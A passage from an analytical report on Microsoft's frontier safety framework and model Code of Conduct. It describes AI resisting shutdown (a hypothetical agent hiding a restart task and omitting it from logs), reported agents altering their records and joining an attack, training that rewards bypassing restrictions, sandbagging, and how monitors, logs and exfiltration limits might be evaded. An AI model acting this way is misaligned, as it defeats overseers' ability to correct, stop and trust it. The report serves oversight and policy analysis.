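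Restricting who can use a model is much less useful against the critical level, where the danger is that a laboratory's AI accelerates its own research, because the laboratory is the one user Microsoft wouldn't exclude. Microsoft doesn't explain in the framework whether using a model for internal research counts as deployment. If internal use doesn't count, the company could run a critical model in its laboratory without the approval it needs for a release, although the pause clause would still cover development.

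The most useful safeguard would be to keep people in charge of the research, for example by requiring them to approve each change before the next training run and by capping the computing power that agents can use. Microsoft's examples include neither measure. However, someone could argue that requiring one person to click "approve" once per training run means the pipeline is no longer fully automated and the model is no longer critical. A careful tester would answer that the model can still do all the work.

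### What Microsoft has published about MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is the best-documented test of how Microsoft applies the framework, but no framework rating for it seems to be public. There is none in the model card, the safety sections of the technical report, the launch announcement or the short account of the model in the 2026 transparency report.

The public benchmarks allow a rough guess. Microsoft compares the model with its rivals on three tests of agentic coding, in which a model works on software over many steps:

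| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5% | 80.8% | Not reported |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% |

A model that fails about half the problems on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't do the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level, so a medium rating looks like the best guess. But Microsoft got these scores using a very simple setup with at most two tools. The more determined testing that the framework calls for might produce higher scores.

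Microsoft is also training for the ability that separates the framework's medium level from its high level. Microsoft AI says it trained the model in more than 8 million practice environments, and it lists "recovering from intermediate mistakes" among the workflows the model suits. Customers need this ability in a coding assistant, but it is also close to what the high level describes as correcting for complex errors.

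The safety testing covered autonomy much less thoroughly. Microsoft's own red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, ran more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy categories. Each scenario was a conversation of five to ten turns, and none tested agents' use of tools. A second round, by Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside firms, included misuse of code and cyberattacks. But in the same part of the report, Microsoft states that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". Those evaluations would most directly inform a rating.

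Microsoft gives a somewhat different picture in its September 2026 transparency report. It says the development teams identified "agentic risks" as one of the key risks to measure and manage in MAI-Thinking-1, alongside harmful content and cyber misuse. It also mentions "broader testing" between the private preview in June and the public preview in August. That testing may have filled the gap, but Microsoft doesn't describe it or give results in that account.

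There are at least three innocent explanations for the missing rating. MAI-Thinking-1 may have used too little computing power to come under the framework. It may have been covered but not stood out in the first screening, so Microsoft never rated it. This is plausible, since it didn't have the best score on any of the eight mathematics, science and coding tests in Microsoft's main comparison. Or Microsoft may have rated it and not yet published the result. The public can't tell which explanation is correct, though Microsoft could easily clarify.

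An informative statement needn't reveal anything dangerous. In the framework, Microsoft suggests that a model's documentation could list tasks the model "robustly fails to complete" and would have to complete to be rated high or critical. For autonomy, the list might be two-day projects with the model's success rate on each. If Microsoft published it, customers would know what not to delegate, and everyone else could see how far the model was from the threshold.

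### Coding models and the limits of the framework's scope

The specialised coding models may be closer to the high level than MAI-Thinking-1 but less likely to come under the framework. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that works as an agent in real software projects and has 138 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active at a time. By the rule of thumb that puts MAI-Thinking-1 near the EU's threshold, this model would have needed more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, about ten times as many as Microsoft used for the base of the much larger MAI-Thinking-1. Later training also counts, but it would have to add an enormous amount of compute to reach the threshold.

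The card names an authorised representative in Dublin, gives an EU release date and links to a public summary of the training data. Microsoft therefore seems to treat the model as general-purpose under EU law, with the lighter duties that apply below the threshold. Those duties mainly cover documentation and copyright, and don't include an autonomy rating.

MAI Code 2, from November 2026, makes the question more pressing. Microsoft AI claims that it comes close to Claude Opus 5.5 and reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol. These claims only compare models and don't show what share of coding tasks any of them can do. The Indian Express also cautions that Microsoft's comparisons use selected benchmarks. But if Opus 5.5 can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert, Microsoft would struggle to argue that MAI Code 2 can't. Microsoft would then be selling a model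 with a skill it officially classes as high-risk, and whether anyone had to rate that skill would depend on the computing power used in training.

Most of Microsoft's scrutiny of autonomy may happen elsewhere. Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses of AI between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 30 percent of them involved agents that operate computers, other agentic products or autonomy in office work. These reviews look at a particular product and its users, where the practical problems often are. But they are a poor substitute for a rating, because a review of an office assistant won't show whether the model inside it could do AI research. The rating will matter most for the general-purpose frontier model that The Indian Express says Microsoft is also building.

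### The agreements with the American and British institutes

Outside testing could make up for some of what Microsoft doesn't publish. Microsoft has a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a collaboration agreement with the UK AI Security Institute. It says these agreements let evaluators with national security expertise study how its models behave under difficult conditions, including attempts to misuse them or bypass their safeguards. Microsoft is also working with the American centre on ways to detect attacks that compromise agents' workflows, and has research partnerships on evaluation with institutes in Australia and Singapore.

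The agreements are useful because government testers don't answer to Microsoft and can compare its models with those of other companies. The UK institute also has relevant experience, since it already studies how quickly autonomous abilities are improving. But in its account of what the evaluators can do, Microsoft doesn't promise to give the institutes every frontier model before release or to wait for their findings. It also doesn't say that either institute tested MAI-Thinking-1.

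Under the framework, Microsoft sometimes gives outside evaluators access to the model and sometimes only asks them to review its internal testing. A review can catch bad reasoning but not a skill that the internal testers never looked for. Direct access is particularly important for testing autonomy, because evaluators need to run the model on long tasks with good tools. A model that struggles early in a task may do better once someone gives it a better way to keep notes.

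Even with full access, the institutes would only inform a decision that Microsoft makes itself.

### The levels beside Suleyman's objections

Suleyman objects to systems that act independently of people, set their own goals or improve themselves. The autonomy levels correspond to these properties only in part:

| Level | Acts independently | Sets its own goals | Improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
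| Low | On a few basic tasks | Not covered | No |
| Medium | On tasks worth a few hours, with human help when things go wrong | Not covered | No |
| High | On tasks worth several days, or on nearly all coding | Not covered | Not necessarily, though it could do much of the engineering |
| Critical | Throughout AI research and development | Not covered | Yes, if anyone lets it work on its own successor |

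The column on goals is the clearest mismatch. All four levels describe how well a model carries out a task, regardless of who chose the task. A model that pursued aims nobody had given it would get the same autonomy rating as an obedient model with the same skills. If Microsoft's framework covers such a model at all, it would have to be under loss of control, which has no levels yet.

Self-improvement fits better, but the levels rate what a model can do, while Suleyman mostly talks about what a system does. If Microsoft had a model that could automate all AI research but never used it in a training run, the model would be rated critical even though it wasn't improving itself. Rating the ability is the more cautious choice here, because Microsoft would have to protect the model before anyone misused it. But a weak model that adjusted its own training every night without anyone checking, and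 got slightly better at sorting invoices, would still rate low. The rating would miss the practice that Suleyman objects to, though the harm would probably be small.

It is harder to identify the level at which Suleyman would want Microsoft to stop. His statements and the framework both leave room for a model rated high that works for days within firm limits. They differ on models rated critical. A model that could run AI research by itself is the most obvious candidate for his December 2025 pledge, under which Microsoft would stop work until it had proof of safety. Under the framework, Microsoft could finish building that model, rate it critical and then start work on the safeguards.

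## Loss of control, a tracked risk without thresholds

Loss of control is the only category in the framework that would cover a model pursuing aims nobody had given it. Microsoft began to track this risk in the 2026 version and defines it as a model's ability to "undermine effective human control through adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", to the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down after deployment.

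### How loss of control differs from autonomy

An agent that can run a two-week software project by itself would rate high for advanced autonomy, but it could still be under an engineer's control. If the engineer told it to stop on the fourth day, while it was halfway through moving a database, it might stop, record how far it got and wait for instructions.

A second agent processes expense claims. It would rate low on autonomy because it gets stuck on anything that would take a person more than an hour. In training it earned a reward for every claim it processed, and it learned to schedule a task that restarts it whenever an administrator shuts it down. It leaves this task out of its activity log. A competent administrator would find the task in an afternoon, and the damage might be a few taxi fares paid twice. Until then, nobody can reliably shut the agent down because of its deception,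 so this is loss of control in a model with hardly any autonomy. It's more worrying than the damage suggests, because the same training might teach a stronger model a trick that takes months to find.

The first agent is obedient but still hard to classify, because Microsoft defines loss of control as an ability. An agent that can run a software project could probably hide a restart task much better than the expenses agent did, so the definition, read literally, covers the first agent too.

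Researchers distinguish a model's ability to do something from its propensity, or tendency, to do it, and the two need different tests. To measure ability, testers instruct a model to evade them and see whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, they give it ordinary work with an opportunity to evade them and see whether it tries. Microsoft doesn't specify which it will rate. If it rates ability, the loss-of-control rating will rise with general skill and largely duplicate the autonomy scale. If it rates propensity, the obedient agent will pass and the expenses agent will fail, which is closer to what most people mean by losing control.

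The definition also leaves out cases where people lose the ability to shut a model down even though it hasn't deceived anyone or adapted to anything. A hospital might let a model schedule its operating theatres, lose the staff who used to do it, and then find that it can't switch the model off without cancelling surgery. Because of the phrase "when deployed", the definition also doesn't clearly cover events during testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face before any release. Microsoft's testers could still treat such an event as evidence of what a model would do after deployment.

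### A rating with no scale

The appendix to the 2026 version has separate tables of levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but only two sentences on loss of control. In them, Microsoft says it is "researching approaches to evaluating models for loss of control risk" before deployment and setting "risk acceptance criteria", meaning rules for how much of the risk it would tolerate.

The entry on harmful manipulation repeats those two sentences almost word for word, but adds that Microsoft forbids customers to use its AI services to manipulate people. Microsoft therefore has at least one rule in place while the research continues. It has no equivalent for loss of control, and a rule for customers wouldn't help much there because the problem is the model's own behavior.

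Microsoft's staff must score a model for each tracked capability, but the company has published no thresholds for loss of control. Staff might leave that score blank, use internal criteria, or borrow the autonomy rating.

Microsoft's own account doesn't make clear whether adding loss of control to the framework changed its practices. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company lists updating the framework "to address loss of control risks" among its investments of the past year. Later in the report, it says the changes involved no shift in operational policy. Both statements can be true if Microsoft was already managing this risk in a way it hadn't published, or if adding it to the tracked risks changed little in practice.

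The first screen leaves another gap because none of the six general abilities it measures shows whether a model accepts correction. For now, a model must be checked for evasiveness only if it does well on this screen. The expenses agent would do badly on all six abilities and would never get a deeper assessment. Microsoft intends to move the screen towards direct tests of the five tracked capabilities as evaluations improve.

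### What could trigger a pause

The pause clause doesn't depend on a rating, so it could apply to loss of control. For biological weapons or cyberattacks, though, the ratings lead up to a decision to pause. If a model rated high still isn't down to medium after Microsoft has added safeguards, the safeguards have clearly failed. For loss of control, someone has to conclude directly from an observation that Microsoft can't manage the risk.

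The observation could come from open-ended red teaming, incident monitoring or outside experts, which Microsoft describes as ways of finding new risks. It could also come from the risk models Microsoft builds of specific scenarios for each tracked capability, or from an employee who reports a concern. In each case, someone would still have to decide how much evidence is too much.

Suppose testers give an agent 200 tasks, and it switches off its own logging in three of them. The engineers remove its access to the logging settings and run 200 more tasks, and nothing goes wrong. By a standard statistical rule, no failures in 200 independent runs means the true failure rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5 percent. If customers started 100,000 sessions a day, that result would still be consistent with as many as 1,500 failures daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach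 and on a limit that someone set beforehand. Without a limit, two teams could disagree about whether the fix is sufficient, and neither would be misreading the framework.

Even that estimate holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, its Mythos model privately considered whether it was being tested. This suspicion was most common in the scenarios most relevant here, including resisting shutdown. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, a clean result is much weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

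The pause clause could apply to loss of control, but Microsoft would most likely invoke it after an incident had made the evidence indisputable. That is late, because loss of control means people can no longer correct the AI system.

### What the three laws require

Microsoft's change log cites the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act. The EU Code is the most likely source of the entries on loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its safety chapter names four risks that companies must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Microsoft already tracked the first two in 2025 and then added the other two. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and Microsoft's definition uses the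 same three verbs. OpenAI's definition does too, in a document also titled *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the Californian and European rules.

The Code requires signatories to set risk tiers for each of the four risks it names. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The Code allows other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers, but not for these four. It also reverses the default in Microsoft's pause clause, because signatories may continue with a model only once they have judged its risks acceptable, whereas the clause lets Microsoft continue unless it finds a risk it can't mitigate.

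The appendix entry falls short by that standard, but Microsoft isn't necessarily breaking the Code. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, and MAI-Thinking-1 may not be one of them. Companies also don't have to publish everything they send to the European Commission. OpenAI calls its document a public summary of a longer one, and Microsoft may likewise have given the Commission unpublished tiers for loss of control. However, Microsoft doesn't describe its framework as a summary.

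California's law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Two of the ways a model can cause such an incident are evading the control of its developer or user, and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Microsoft has not adopted either of these, while OpenAI has copied both into its definition of loss of control.

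The Californian law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't clearly require a separate threshold for each kind of incident, so Microsoft could point to its levels for cyberattacks and autonomy. Those levels would reasonably cover an agent that steals money, but they are a poor fit for an agent that evades its developer, since the autonomy levels don't measure evasion. Developers must also explain how they manage risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI accordingly extends its process to some internal uses. Microsoft limits its definition to deployed models, which may leave out internal use.

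California also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. These reporting duties may do more than the framework to reveal a loss of control, because an incident triggers them rather than a rating. But they apply only after a model has misbehaved, and both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

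### Whether the safeguards would work

Microsoft's safeguards were easier to match to its original three risks than to loss of control. A model can refuse a request for help with a weapon, and encryption can protect its weights from theft. But refusals don't apply when a model acts on its own, because nobody has made a request. Documentation describes a model's intended uses to customers but doesn't restrain the model. Abuse monitoring is aimed at customers who break Microsoft's terms, though it might catch a misbehaving agent if the agent's actions happened to resemble those of a criminal customer.

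Releasing a model in stages would help more. If 50 companies are using the expenses agent and one of them finds the hidden restart task, Microsoft has to warn 50 customers instead of 50,000. Trusted users are also more likely to report something strange.

Microsoft's protections against the theft of model weights also help against a model escaping, because the model would have to copy its own weights out of the network. Microsoft expects to limit how fast data can leave the network that holds a critical model. According to Microsoft's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, the model has about 962 billion parameters, which would take up 962 gigabytes at one byte each. Copying them through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take about 11 days, which gives people time to notice, whether a person or the model is doing the copying.

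This protection has two weaknesses. Microsoft expects to require such limits only for models rated critical, and loss of control has no critical level, so the limits would apply only to a model rated critical for another risk. They also do nothing about a model that stays on its server, as the expenses agent did.

The measures that fit the problem better are ones that watch or limit the model. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), lists four that OpenAI had set out as possibilities:

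- a second AI that supervises an agent and looks for harmful actions or scheming
- human approval of actions, either by default or when the supervising AI raises an alarm
- reasoning that people can read and that faithfully reflects what the model is doing
- a log of every action in a database that nobody can edit

The expenses agent could not have hidden its restart task from the fourth of these measures. They aren't a guarantee, though. OpenAI had described them by November 2025, and in July 2026 some of its agents tried to alter their own records.

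In the 2025 version, Microsoft wrote that it used one such measure, automated monitoring of chain-of-thought outputs "as appropriate". In this kind of monitoring, another program reads the model's working notes and flags anything suspicious, such as a plan to avoid shutdown. It works best on models that think in readable text, as MAI-Thinking-1 does. The 2026 version replaces that sentence with a longer passage on responding to incidents, which covers investigations, reports to regulators and reviews afterwards.

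The new passage is an improvement for incidents in general. But the revision that added loss of control also removed Microsoft's only published example of a safeguard that examines a model's reasoning, and loss of control is the risk that safeguard suits best. Microsoft may have had a harmless reason. Researchers have grounds to doubt that a model's written reasoning always reflects how it reached its answer, and a company might prefer not to promise a method that could stop working. If that was the reason, explaining it would have been more useful than deleting the sentence.

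Microsoft does much more to control agents in its products, where administrators can block an agent or revoke its access. Its threat modelling for agents also covers permission escalation and interference between agents, both of which are close to loss of control. But Microsoft doesn't connect these practices to a loss-of-control rating.

### Outside gradings

The most detailed outside grading of Microsoft's framework dates from before the new entry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) appeared in December 2025 and therefore judged the 2025 version. Its researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four areas. No company scored above 50 percent in any area, and Microsoft scored 18 percent overall:

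| Area | Microsoft | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 22% | 32% | 26% |
| Analysing risks | 13% | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 27% | 38% | 41% |
| Governance | 25% | 12% | 35% | 49% |
| Overall | 18% | 20% | 33% | 34% |

Microsoft scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on treating risks and much higher on governance. Its worst result, by a wide margin, was 7 percent for identifying risks, the area in which a missing risk should count most heavily. The 2026 version would probably do better there, because it adds two capabilities and now describes how Microsoft searches for unknown risks and models the scenarios behind known ones. The overall scores look like simple averages of the four areas, so tripling the 7 percent and changing nothing else would raise Microsoft's total to about 22 percent. The empty appendix entry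 would presumably still lower its score for analysis.

Scores like these depend heavily on who awards them. The same study gives Meta 21 percent and notes that another grader, AI Lab Watch, gave it 5 percent, though the two agreed on Google DeepMind's score. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the finding that every framework scored poorly.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, including Microsoft's, and describes what they have in common without scoring them. It lists versions from late 2025, so it too covers Microsoft's 2025 text. No outside grading of the 2026 version has been found.

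### The argument that the science is too young

Microsoft hasn't defended the empty entry at any length, but a good argument for it is that nobody knows how to measure loss of control well, and a bad threshold could be worse than none. If Microsoft set the threshold at, say, deceiving testers in one run out of ten, the number would look precise but nobody could justify it. A model just under the threshold would get a low rating, and the Executive Officers might approve it with more confidence than they would with no threshold.

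Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject that needs more work. If models can often tell that they are being tested, propensity tests are unreliable in the cases where the answer is most important. Microsoft argues in its transparency report that evaluations of individual models work less well when several agents and tools interact. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a shared message board, and a test of a single agent might have found nothing wrong.

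Other developers had the same science to work with, and some of them published more. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) treats loss of control as one of two main categories of risk, alongside malicious use. Google's framework of September 2025, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, focuses on detecting when a model's reasoning becomes good enough to undermine human control if nobody adds safeguards. OpenAI went furthest, with three tiers for loss of control:

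| Tier | Skill | Ability to evade people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations, when strongly prompted |
| 2 | Roughly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection by various tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

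OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the parts that concern self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially. That label largely addresses the worry about misleading people, because readers can see both what OpenAI is looking for and how little confidence it has in the scale.

The tiers are imperfect because each combines skill with evasion, which makes both the obedient software agent and the evasive expenses agent hard to place. The expenses agent deceives without prompting, which is worse than tier 1 describes, but it has far less skill than tier 2 requires. If Microsoft had copied OpenAI's scale, it would still have missed the case that its current screen misses.

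Still, OpenAI's examples for its tiers are testable. At tier 2, a model can get subtle flaws in software past expert reviewers. Testers can ask a model to do this and count how often the reviewers find the flaw. This measures ability, so testers don't have to catch the model misbehaving of its own accord, although a model might still underperform on purpose. Uncertainty about propensity is a good reason not to publish a propensity threshold, but it's not a reason to omit one for ability.

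Microsoft also accepted this kind of uncertainty when it chose qualitative levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy because the science was young. Those levels are vague in places but much better than nothing. Microsoft's lack of levels is easiest to defend for harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has no tiers either. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits that risk better than testing beforehand. But Google DeepMind (2025) had introduced a threshold for it five months before Microsoft's revision. So for each of the two risks that Microsoft left without levels, another company had published something.

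As a middle course, Microsoft could also have named events that would automatically send a model to the Executive Officers, such as a confirmed attempt to alter its logs or to keep running after an order to stop. Such a rule would have needed no new science or probability estimates, and it would have applied to the expenses agent as well as to a superhuman one. It would also have given staff instructions to follow while the research continued, which the current entry lacks. Microsoft has promised to discuss improvements at least every twelve months, so the next discussion is due by February 2027.

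By then, Microsoft AI expects to be training models on its Code of Conduct, which requires them to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reported that the company designed the Code to work alongside the framework where the framework applies. To check whether a model follows the shutdown rule, Microsoft will need the loss-of-control tests it is still researching.

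## The 2026 Code of Conduct for Microsoft's models

Microsoft tracks loss of control in the framework but hasn't stated a threshold for it. In the draft Code of Conduct, it addresses the same problem with rules for how a model should behave when people try to direct or stop it. The draft is 37 pages long and took Microsoft five to six months, according to The Indian Express, so the work began around the time in spring 2026 when Suleyman gave up most of his responsibility for Copilot to concentrate on models.

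The Code covers only models that Microsoft builds itself. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points to a glossary line that excludes other models, even if Microsoft uses or hosts them. The Code covers MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which Microsoft has built into GitHub Copilot, but not other companies' models in Copilot, so a programmer could move outside the Code by picking one of them from a menu.

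### Whose instructions count

Microsoft ranks the Code first, then the policies of the operator (any organisation or person that builds a product on an MAI model), then the user's preferences. If a bank builds a customer assistant and tells it to discuss only banking, the assistant won't help a customer with a poem. But if the bank tells it to hide its activity from auditors, the assistant should ignore that instruction.

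Operators and users can change much about a model, but they can't override Microsoft's Absolute Constraints and Human Control Requirements. According to Help Net Security, the forbidden uses include work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, offensive cyber operations, large-scale manipulation, child sexual abuse material, terrorism, and mass surveillance of civilians.

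Elsewhere the model has to use judgement. Microsoft wants it to consider how likely and severe a harm would be, whether people could reverse it and how directly the answer would contribute to it, and to weigh that against the drawbacks of refusing a legitimate request. This is hard in computer security because a criminal may ask for nearly the same code as a company's own tester, who may need a working attack to prove that a flaw exists. Microsoft allows the tester's request if the work is authorised and lawful.

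The Code also covers instructions from outside the three ranks. As Hennis explains, web pages, files, tool output and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. This rule addresses prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in a web page or file and hope that an AI agent will obey them when it reads the text. The rule would have mattered in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that other agents were discussing on a message board. An agent following it would have treated a call to join as information about the other agents and carried on with its own task.

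### The rules on human control

The accounts by Help Net Security, Hennis and InfoCom agree on the main requirements. A model must:

- never resist people who interrupt, correct, override or shut it down
- stay within the task that people authorised and not start goals of its own
- use only the access the task needs, and not get around the restrictions of its environment
- stop at an agreed point, and not continue or restart without new permission
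- tell people about operations with lasting effects before it runs them
- keep the record of its actions open to human auditors
- reason, and talk to other AI systems, in a way that people can follow

The rule about goals fills a gap in the framework, where the autonomy levels don't account for who chose a model's task. It also works fairly well for intermediate goals, because a model can choose its own steps within the authorised scope. Somebody still has to write that scope carefully, because an instruction like "Get this software running" could cover almost anything, including changes to another team's server.

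Help Net Security's list of requirements does not cover self-improvement. A model that engineers had authorised to work on its successor could accept every correction, keep perfect records, stop on time and still speed up AI research enormously. Of the three kinds of AI that Suleyman says nobody should build, rules for an obedient model do least to prevent self-improving AI, because the people giving the orders decide whether to pursue it.

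Microsoft also tells models to fail a task rather than break the Code to complete it. This rule matters because developers often train agents by rewarding finished tasks, which teaches them whatever behaviour gets tasks finished. Suppose an agent completes 40 percent of its practice tasks when it respects a restriction and 90 percent when it bypasses the restriction. If Microsoft's grader detects a share *d* of bypasses and gives them no reward, the average reward for bypassing is 0.9 × (1 − *d*), which falls below 0.4 only when *d* is above about 56 percent. With a weaker grader, training would still favour bypassing, especially the kinds that are hardest to detect. The rule is a good one, but its effect depends on how well Microsoft can detect violations during training.

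In Hennis's summary, the model should fail a task if success would "meaningfully" violate the Code. This leaves a loophole, because the model itself has to judge what is meaningful, probably in the middle of a task it has strong reasons to finish.

### What Microsoft promises about itself

Most of the Code consists of instructions to models, and Microsoft's own promises are fewer and less precise. In the main one, which Help Net Security quotes, Microsoft commits to models that are "explicitly designed for people first" and that stay under human control. This promise states a purpose, and it would be hard to show that Microsoft had broken it.

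Some of the other promises are more concrete. Help Net Security reports that MAI models will go through red-teaming, safety evaluations and reviews before and after deployment, and that Microsoft intends to use guardrails and monitoring against misuse. InfoCom reports that Microsoft has committed not to allow communication that people can't understand, so that researchers or automated systems can monitor how a model works. Microsoft also says it will accept less generality, autonomy or capability if control requires it.

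The promise about readable reasoning is the most useful of these for containment. When Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026, it removed the sentence about monitoring a model's chain of thought. In September it promised to keep the chain of thought readable. Monitoring requires readable reasoning, but keeping it readable doesn't mean Microsoft monitors it. Microsoft could now easily add a public statement that it checks the reasoning of its most capable models.

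The promises, as Help Net Security summarizes them, include no outside body to verify them and no limit on computing power, either of which outsiders could check more easily than a commitment to put people first. Hennis advises companies that buy MAI models to treat the Code as evidence, not as a control, because they can't verify it themselves. Microsoft similarly calls the Code a north star and not a guarantee of how its models perform today.

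### Testing the Code against Suleyman's distinction

A rule that works through training is alignment, and Suleyman argued in January 2026 that alignment without enforced limits amounts to asking nicely. By that standard, the Code needs something behind it that works even on a model that has stopped cooperating. Many of its rules could have such a counterpart:

| What the model should do | What could enforce it without the model's cooperation |
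|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | A switch on a machine that the model can't reach |
| Stop when its permission ends | Passwords and access keys that expire at the same moment |
| Use only the access it needs | An account with no other permissions |
| Keep its records open to auditors | A log that the model can add to but not edit |
| Communicate readably | A monitor that blocks messages it can't interpret, though a readable message may still mislead |
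| Start no goals of its own | Nothing direct, though limits on tools reduce what such a goal could achieve |

The measures in the first four rows are ordinary security engineering, and Microsoft's other policies already limit agents' tools and require reliable shutdown mechanisms. The last two rows concern a model's reasoning and goals. Suleyman worries about these properties most, but Microsoft relies mostly on training to control them.

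Digital Trends reports that Microsoft describes its models as subordinate, aligned and contained, and Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo* (2026) says that the company builds in the constraints during both training and deployment. This is consistent with Suleyman's position, but Microsoft has published more detail on alignment than on containment. He would have a stronger answer to his own objection if Microsoft set out, next to each rule, the limit that applies when a model breaks it.

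### The first evaluations

Microsoft's programme for checking compliance is called Humanist AI Evaluations. The first version covers 15 behaviours, ranging from transparency to support for people's autonomy. InfoCom reports that Microsoft breaks each behaviour into smaller traits that testers can score separately. Microsoft expects the tests to change as the Code and the models develop.

The sample scenarios in the Code's appendix are conversations that Microsoft generated with MAI-Thinking-1. In one, a user wants an emotional bond with the model, and the model should make clear that it is artificial. In another, a user asks the model to make a major personal decision for them, and it should decline. Others test whether the model gives false reassurance or claims without evidence that one thing caused another.

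The scenario closest to containment involves a file transfer. When told to stop, the model must stop the transfer and must not undo the completed part, because reversing it would mean taking further actions after an order to stop. Some of the original files might also be gone by then. A person who wants the files moved back can ask for that separately.

Such a test can show whether a model understands the rule. It's much weaker evidence about what the model will do during a long autonomous task, partly because rare violations become likely over many steps. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step. In 300 test conversations of five steps each, testers would have a 22 percent chance of seeing no violation. In a single task of 2,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 86 percent.

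Violations are also unlikely to be random. On a long task, a model may find a password someone left in a file, meet a restriction that blocks hours of finished work, or exchange messages with other agents. It may have received the instruction to stop at six o'clock a thousand steps earlier. A synthetic conversation can describe these situations, but the model only writes what it would do, and a wrong answer has no consequences. Microsoft's safety tests of MAI-Thinking-1 had the same limitation because its red-teamers used short conversations without tools. A better test of the shutdown rule would give an agent real tools in an isolated copy of a company's systems, let it work for a day, and then tell it to stop when stopping would be most disruptive.

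With MAI-Thinking-1 writing the examples, Microsoft could easily produce thousands of variations. But a model is unlikely to write a test for a trick that neither it nor its developers have come up with. Real incidents, including several involving OpenAI's agents in July, would be a good supplement.

Microsoft should report scores for the control behaviours separately and set a minimum for each, because an average can hide a failure. A model with full marks on 14 behaviours and 40 percent on accepting shutdown would average 96 percent, despite resisting shutdown more often than not. Microsoft acknowledges that many of the 15 behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing. It is easier to measure whether a process stopped after an order to stop.

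Any published result would still be an advance. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published detailed rules for their models' behaviour, but nobody had systematically audited whether the models followed them.

### The Code and the framework

The Code also complements Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and human rights statement, but it works alongside the framework only "where applicable", probably because the framework has a narrower scope. The Code covers every MAI model, while the framework covers only models the law requires it to cover, so a small coding model could have to follow the Code without being assessed under the framework.

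Microsoft doesn't appear to rank the Code and the framework explicitly, but it says the Code is no substitute for safety, legal or governance processes inside or outside the company. Hennis adds that the chain of command governs how models behave and leaves contracts and legal duties unchanged. The framework therefore probably prevails on company decisions, such as whether to release a model. The chain of command puts the Code above operators and users, but not above Microsoft's Executive Officers.

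The framework and the Code could conflict during testing. The framework lets testers fine-tune a model to find out the most it could do to help someone build a weapon, but the Code requires a model to refuse that help whoever asks. If a refusal ended the test, Microsoft wouldn't learn what a thief could do with the stolen weights, so the framework has to take precedence here. Microsoft could remove any doubt by stating that the Absolute Constraints don't apply to controlled safety tests.

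Microsoft acknowledges that some authorised organisations in national security, public safety, cyber defence and sensitive research may need abilities that ordinary settings don't allow. Those customers would presumably get a less restricted model. Releasing that model should require review under the Frontier Governance Framework, but only if the framework covers it.

A weak model that breaks the Code is a more awkward case. An MAI model that behaved like the expenses agent, with its hidden restart task, would violate the Human Control Requirements but would never get a closer look under the framework. Microsoft says in the framework that it handles risks too small to threaten national security or public safety through its broader AI governance. Its reviewers might well block the release, but nothing in the published descriptions of the Code obliges them to, because the Code defines what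 counts as a failure by the model and not what Microsoft must do afterwards. Microsoft could connect the two documents by adding a sentence that makes confirmed evasion grounds for withholding a model.

### The consultation

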